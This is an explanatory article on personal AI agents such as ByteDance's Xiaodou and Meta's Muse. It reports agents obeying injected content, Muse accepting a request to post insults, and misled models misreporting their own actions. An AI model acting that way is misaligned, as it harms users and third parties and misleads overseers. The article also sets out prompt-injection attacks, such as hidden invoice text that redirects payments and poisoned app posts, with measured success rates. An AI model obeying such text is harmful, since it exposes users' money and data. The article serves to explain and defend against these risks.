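Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the invoice as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to treat everything after the mark as information rather than instructions. Because this behavior is learned and not enforced, the right wording in a document can still override it. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no separate channel for data.

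White text works on an agent that extracts the words from a file and ignores their colour. An agent that looks at an image of the page, as ByteDance's UI-TARS does, would probably miss white text, as a person would. Visible text that a person would skip over or dismiss, such as a product review or a chat message, can still mislead it. The attacker can plant such text without breaking into anything, and may need only an ordinary account on an app that the agent reads.

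### Attacks on phone agents

Researchers have tested this kind of attack on phones. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) exposed seven phone agents to misleading content from third parties who had no special access to the device. It measured how often each agent finished its task and how often it followed the misleading content. *MIRAGE* (2026) automated the attack, generating realistic posts and messages to fit the screens of ten popular apps. The attacks had eleven aims, and all five agents tested were vulnerable.

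*MIRAGE* also found that how realistic the injected content looked did not predict whether an attack worked, so a filter that removes clumsy fakes would not be enough. However, the study did not measure how often the agents failed on clean screens, so some of the apparently successful attacks may have been ordinary mistakes in reading the screen.

The five agents in *MIRAGE* used general models. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) also tested models trained specifically to operate phones, which makes it more relevant to a product like the Doubao phone assistant. One of them, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, did what the attacker wanted in 47 of 106 tests (44.3%) and completed the user's task in 54. These results come from the main experiment, in which the researchers deliberately left out safety instructions.

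None of the three studies tested a ByteDance model, and newer models may resist attacks better. But attackers can easily repeat an attack on many people. If a company reduced the success rate to 1% and a criminal sent a malicious email to 100,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 1,000 of the attacks would still succeed.

The closest evidence about ByteDance is the videos from February 2026 in which a message hijacked the phone assistant. There are no reports of such an attack on Xiaodou, and none of the journalists who tested the app tried one.

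### What each defence costs

A confirmation step would have stopped the Cloudsine payment only if the person approving it could see where the money was going. If the agent writes the confirmation message, the hidden text can change that message too. The payment service, rather than the agent, should therefore show the real account and amount. The user also has to know which account is correct, perhaps from last month's payment. Checking takes attention, and users who get frequent requests may start approving them without looking, as Meta's executives warned about Muse.

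Many Chinese apps let users pay small amounts without a password, which removes the last check before a payment. In the Science and Technology Daily article *手机越“懂”你，隐私越透明？*, Ren Longlong, a law lecturer at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, advises people to turn this feature off for phone agents.

Narrow permissions limit what a successful attack can do. An agent that can read a mailbox but not send from it can't email its contents to a stranger, though it might still leak them another way, such as through a web form. An agent that can read login codes may be able to get into accounts the user never linked. Singapore's advisory of 6 November suggests receiving the codes for sensitive accounts in a separate mailbox, The Straits Times reported. Meta stores login details separately and removes one-time codes from the mail that Muse reads, according to *Zuckerberg új mesterséges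 intelligenciája már mindent elintéz helyettünk* (2026), the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's summary of three journalists' tests.

An agent with fewer permissions is less useful, so users have a reason to keep adding more. When a Wired journalist asked Muse for help with a savings goal, it offered to connect to his current and savings accounts. Világgazdaság points out that users can give an agent wide access without handing over everything at once. They only have to accept one convenient offer after another.

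A more thorough defence is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that can act. One model reads the invoice but has no access to the bank, and it can return only a name, an account number and an amount. A second model or an ordinary program makes the payment and never sees the document. A hidden instruction to skip the safety checks then has no effect, because the model that reads it doesn't run the checks.

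But the hidden text could still cause the first model to return the criminal's account number. Separation blocks new commands but not false data, so the system must also compare the account with earlier payments or a list of approved payees. Separation also makes the agent less flexible, because a user who says "do what my boss asks in this email" wants it to follow the commands in the email.

Separating trusted from untrusted content is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because it sees buttons and strangers' comments in the same image. *MIRAGE* suggests that defences could use information from the app about which areas other users can fill. A shopping app, for example, could mark its reviews as untrusted. App developers would have to cooperate, and those of many large apps have refused to give ByteDance's assistant any access.

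Spending limits are simpler. With a limit of 500 yuan a day, an attacker can steal at most that much each day, but the agent can't pay a genuine bill for 2,000 yuan either. A limit also doesn't protect private information.

Logs help people notice an attack and work out what happened. They should come from the software that carried out the actions, because a misled model may report its actions inaccurately. A detailed log is also another store of personal data, and few people will read it every day. An undo button can restore a deleted calendar entry, but it can't take back a message that a stranger has read or reliably reverse a bank transfer.

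A low spending limit and a confirmation screen from the payment service are probably the most useful combination for a shopping agent. Both work even if the model treats everything in the document as true. Limits that exist only as instructions to the model are much weaker, because the attack changes which instructions the model follows.

### When the agent's memory is out of date

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Xiaodou's reminder about a finished project came from a real document that its owner had stopped updating. 凤凰网科技 reported that when the tester raised the problem of old records, the app also listed the risks of carrying old assumptions into new work and mixing conclusions from different versions of a document.

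People also say things they don't mean for long. ifanr's *豆包加入个人助理之战* (2026) gives the example of someone who complains late at night that they never want to do their job again. An agent could store this as a career plan and start sending job advertisements. Another user may have saved hard for a flat last year but want to spend freely on travel this year. A bad search result does no further harm once the user searches again, but a false memory can affect restaurant bookings, schedules and recommendations for months without the user knowing why.

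ifanr cites a workshop report from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that recommends labelling each memory with its source, date and reliability. The system should also separate what the user stated from what the model inferred. For the cat food errand, the record might then look like this:

| Memory | Source | Date | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat eats 60 grams a day | The user said so | 1 November | Use it to estimate when the food will run out |
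| The cat likes salmon | Inferred from two orders | March | Ask before choosing a flavour |
| The cat is on a special diet | A vet's email | Last year | Ask whether this is still true |

Labels don't show whether the cat is still on the diet, but they give the agent a reason to ask. An agent that asks about everything saves little work, though. It makes sense to ask when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and to guess when the user can easily ignore the result. A bad video suggestion wastes a few seconds, but the wrong food could make a sick cat worse.

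### Telling one person about another

A personal agent has access to a good deal of information about people who never agreed to use it. Once someone links an account, the agent may retrieve and share other people's personal information, the Singapore agencies warned, according to CNA's report on their advisory. The phone assistant raised a similar problem when it uploaded screens containing other people's messages, but a personal agent may also pass the information on.

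Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting. The agent finds a conflict in the calendar and tells a colleague that the user has to take their father to a cancer clinic that afternoon. It had permission to read the calendar and send the message, and everything it wrote was true, but the user wanted to say only that they were busy. Checking each permission separately would not catch this, because the harm comes from combining them.

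Showing the user a draft helps when the message is short, but less when it is a 20-page summary built from a year of email, where one sentence might reveal a colleague's salary. A stricter rule would let the agent use a private fact to plan something but not repeat it to anyone without permission. For instance, it could choose a restaurant that suits a guest's allergy without telling the other guests about it. But the agent would have to recognise which facts are private, and this depends on who is reading.

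A test of Muse shows how much an agent can work out about other people. A journalist from The Telegraph jokingly asked it to post insulting comments under her sibling's new Instagram posts. Muse accepted the task without needing the sibling's name, Világgazdaság reported. The journalist deleted the app after 24 hours because she didn't want Meta to see so much of her life.

Xiaodou has enough access to make such mistakes. It can read what the user links and, according to ifanr's review, help send messages through Feishu. The 凤凰网科技 tester had linked a company Feishu account, where files may contain information about colleagues and clients. An employee can approve such a link but may have no right to share the files. The Singapore agencies therefore advise people to ask their employer before linking a work account.

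### Years of memory with one company

The longer someone uses a personal agent, the harder it becomes to leave. In ifanr's example, a rival may have a better model but have no record of which relative is lactose intolerant or which three diets the user has already abandoned. The user would have to explain all this again.

This gives the provider power over its customers. If ByteDance raised the price of Xiaodou's standard tier from 68 to 88 yuan a month, a subscriber would pay 240 yuan more a year. Many would probably accept that to avoid spending weeks teaching another agent. ByteDance could also change its privacy terms or close the product, a real possibility for an app it calls exploratory.

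Importing memories makes it easier to switch assistants. Google lets people paste in a summary of the information their old assistant has about them, or upload their old chats to Gemini. Xiaodou's import feature only moves memories between ByteDance's products, and the launch reports and tests describe no way to export them to a competitor.

Some researchers want to keep the memories outside the agent. The Stanford report describes a portable memory that belongs to the user, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, has promoted a similar idea for nearly ten years through his Solid project. Each person has a personal online data store, or "pod". An agent booking a restaurant requests the user's dietary restrictions from the pod and, with the user's permission, receives those but no medical records. The user keeps the same pod after changing agents.

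This is the best answer to dependence on one provider, but it has several difficulties:

- Companies have little reason to adopt it, because a store of memories is what keeps customers from leaving. ifanr says that Solid has not persuaded the large internet companies to give up control of user data, and that the Stanford report is also pessimistic.
- A new agent may not understand the old one's notes. Moving a chat history is easy, but working out which habits in it are still current is not.
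- An agent that has read a fact can keep a copy. The pod can refuse further requests, but only a contract or a law can make the company delete what it has already received.
- One store with a person's health, finances and friendships in it is a valuable target. An agent with broad access to it could reveal far more after a prompt injection than an agent linked to one mailbox.

A more realistic first step would be to let users download a file listing every memory with its source and date. The old provider could still keep a copy, but a competitor could start with the user's existing memories. ByteDance already transfers memories from Doubao to Xiaodou, so producing such a file is unlikely to be technically hard.

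### Xiaodou's data terms

The tester from 科技狐 argued in his review of Xiaodou that giving up some personal data for a better service can be a fair trade, as long as the user knows about it and controls it. That is reasonable, but the launch reports and tests give users only part of the information they would need.

According to IT之家, ByteDance says that Xiaodou acts within the user's explicit instructions and authorisation. The Feishu reminder shows how broad that authorisation can be. Xiaodou said it began a routine check of recent files once the tester linked the account, although he had not asked it to look for anything. Linking an account therefore seems to count as permission to search it in the background.

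| Question | What launch reports and tests show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What does it collect? | Doubao history and whatever the user links, which can include texts, call records, location, health data and work files | Whether it removes login codes from text messages |
| When does it read linked accounts? | At least once, soon after the user links Feishu | How often it returns, and whether users can stop the checks but keep the link |
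| Where does it keep the data, and for how long? | Call recordings and transcripts are available in the app | Where ByteDance stores memories and copies of linked files, and when it deletes them |
| How do users delete a memory? | They can correct it by telling the app, which also recommends clearing old memories | Whether deletion covers backups and the original in Doubao |
| Which actions need confirmation? | The demonstration video shows a question before a purchase | Whether sending a Feishu message or changing a file also needs approval |
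| Does ByteDance train its models on the data? | Nothing | Whether it does, and whether users can refuse |

Access to text messages deserves the most attention because login codes often arrive by text. If the app doesn't filter out these codes, they could reach a model that also reads documents written by strangers.

ByteDance's terms for its other products don't answer these questions. The company released the consumer phone assistant under a principle of user control over data, according to the headline in 华龙网, a Chongqing news site. Neither that principle nor the confirmation rules in the white paper for the first phone automatically apply to Xiaodou. Hu (2024) noted in *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* that Doubao's privacy policy of March 2024 covered the content of conversations and promised to keep personal data only "for the period necessary to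 provide Doubao services". The same wording could justify keeping a personal agent's data for as long as the account exists, because the agent's service is to remember.

Chinese regulators expect apps to be more specific. On the day Xiaodou opened, they published a list of 86 apps that had broken personal data rules, which IT之家 reproduced in *违法违规收集使用个人信息，86 款移动应用被通报*. They named 55, including Grab and Duolingo, for privacy policies that did not fully list what the app collects and why. Five had problems with correcting or deleting data or closing an account, and two had handled sensitive data without separate consent. Three had sent personalised messages or marketing without offering an easy way to refuse or a version that ignored personal characteristics. The rule on personalisation could matter for Xiaodou's "Guess what you want" page, which depends on personal characteristics.

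Even if the delete button works, a deleted memory could come back. If the 凤凰网科技 tester deletes Xiaodou's memory of his finished video project but leaves Feishu connected, the next background check could find the same document and create the memory again. To prevent this, the app would have to keep a record of the deletion, or he would have to update the document or disconnect Feishu.
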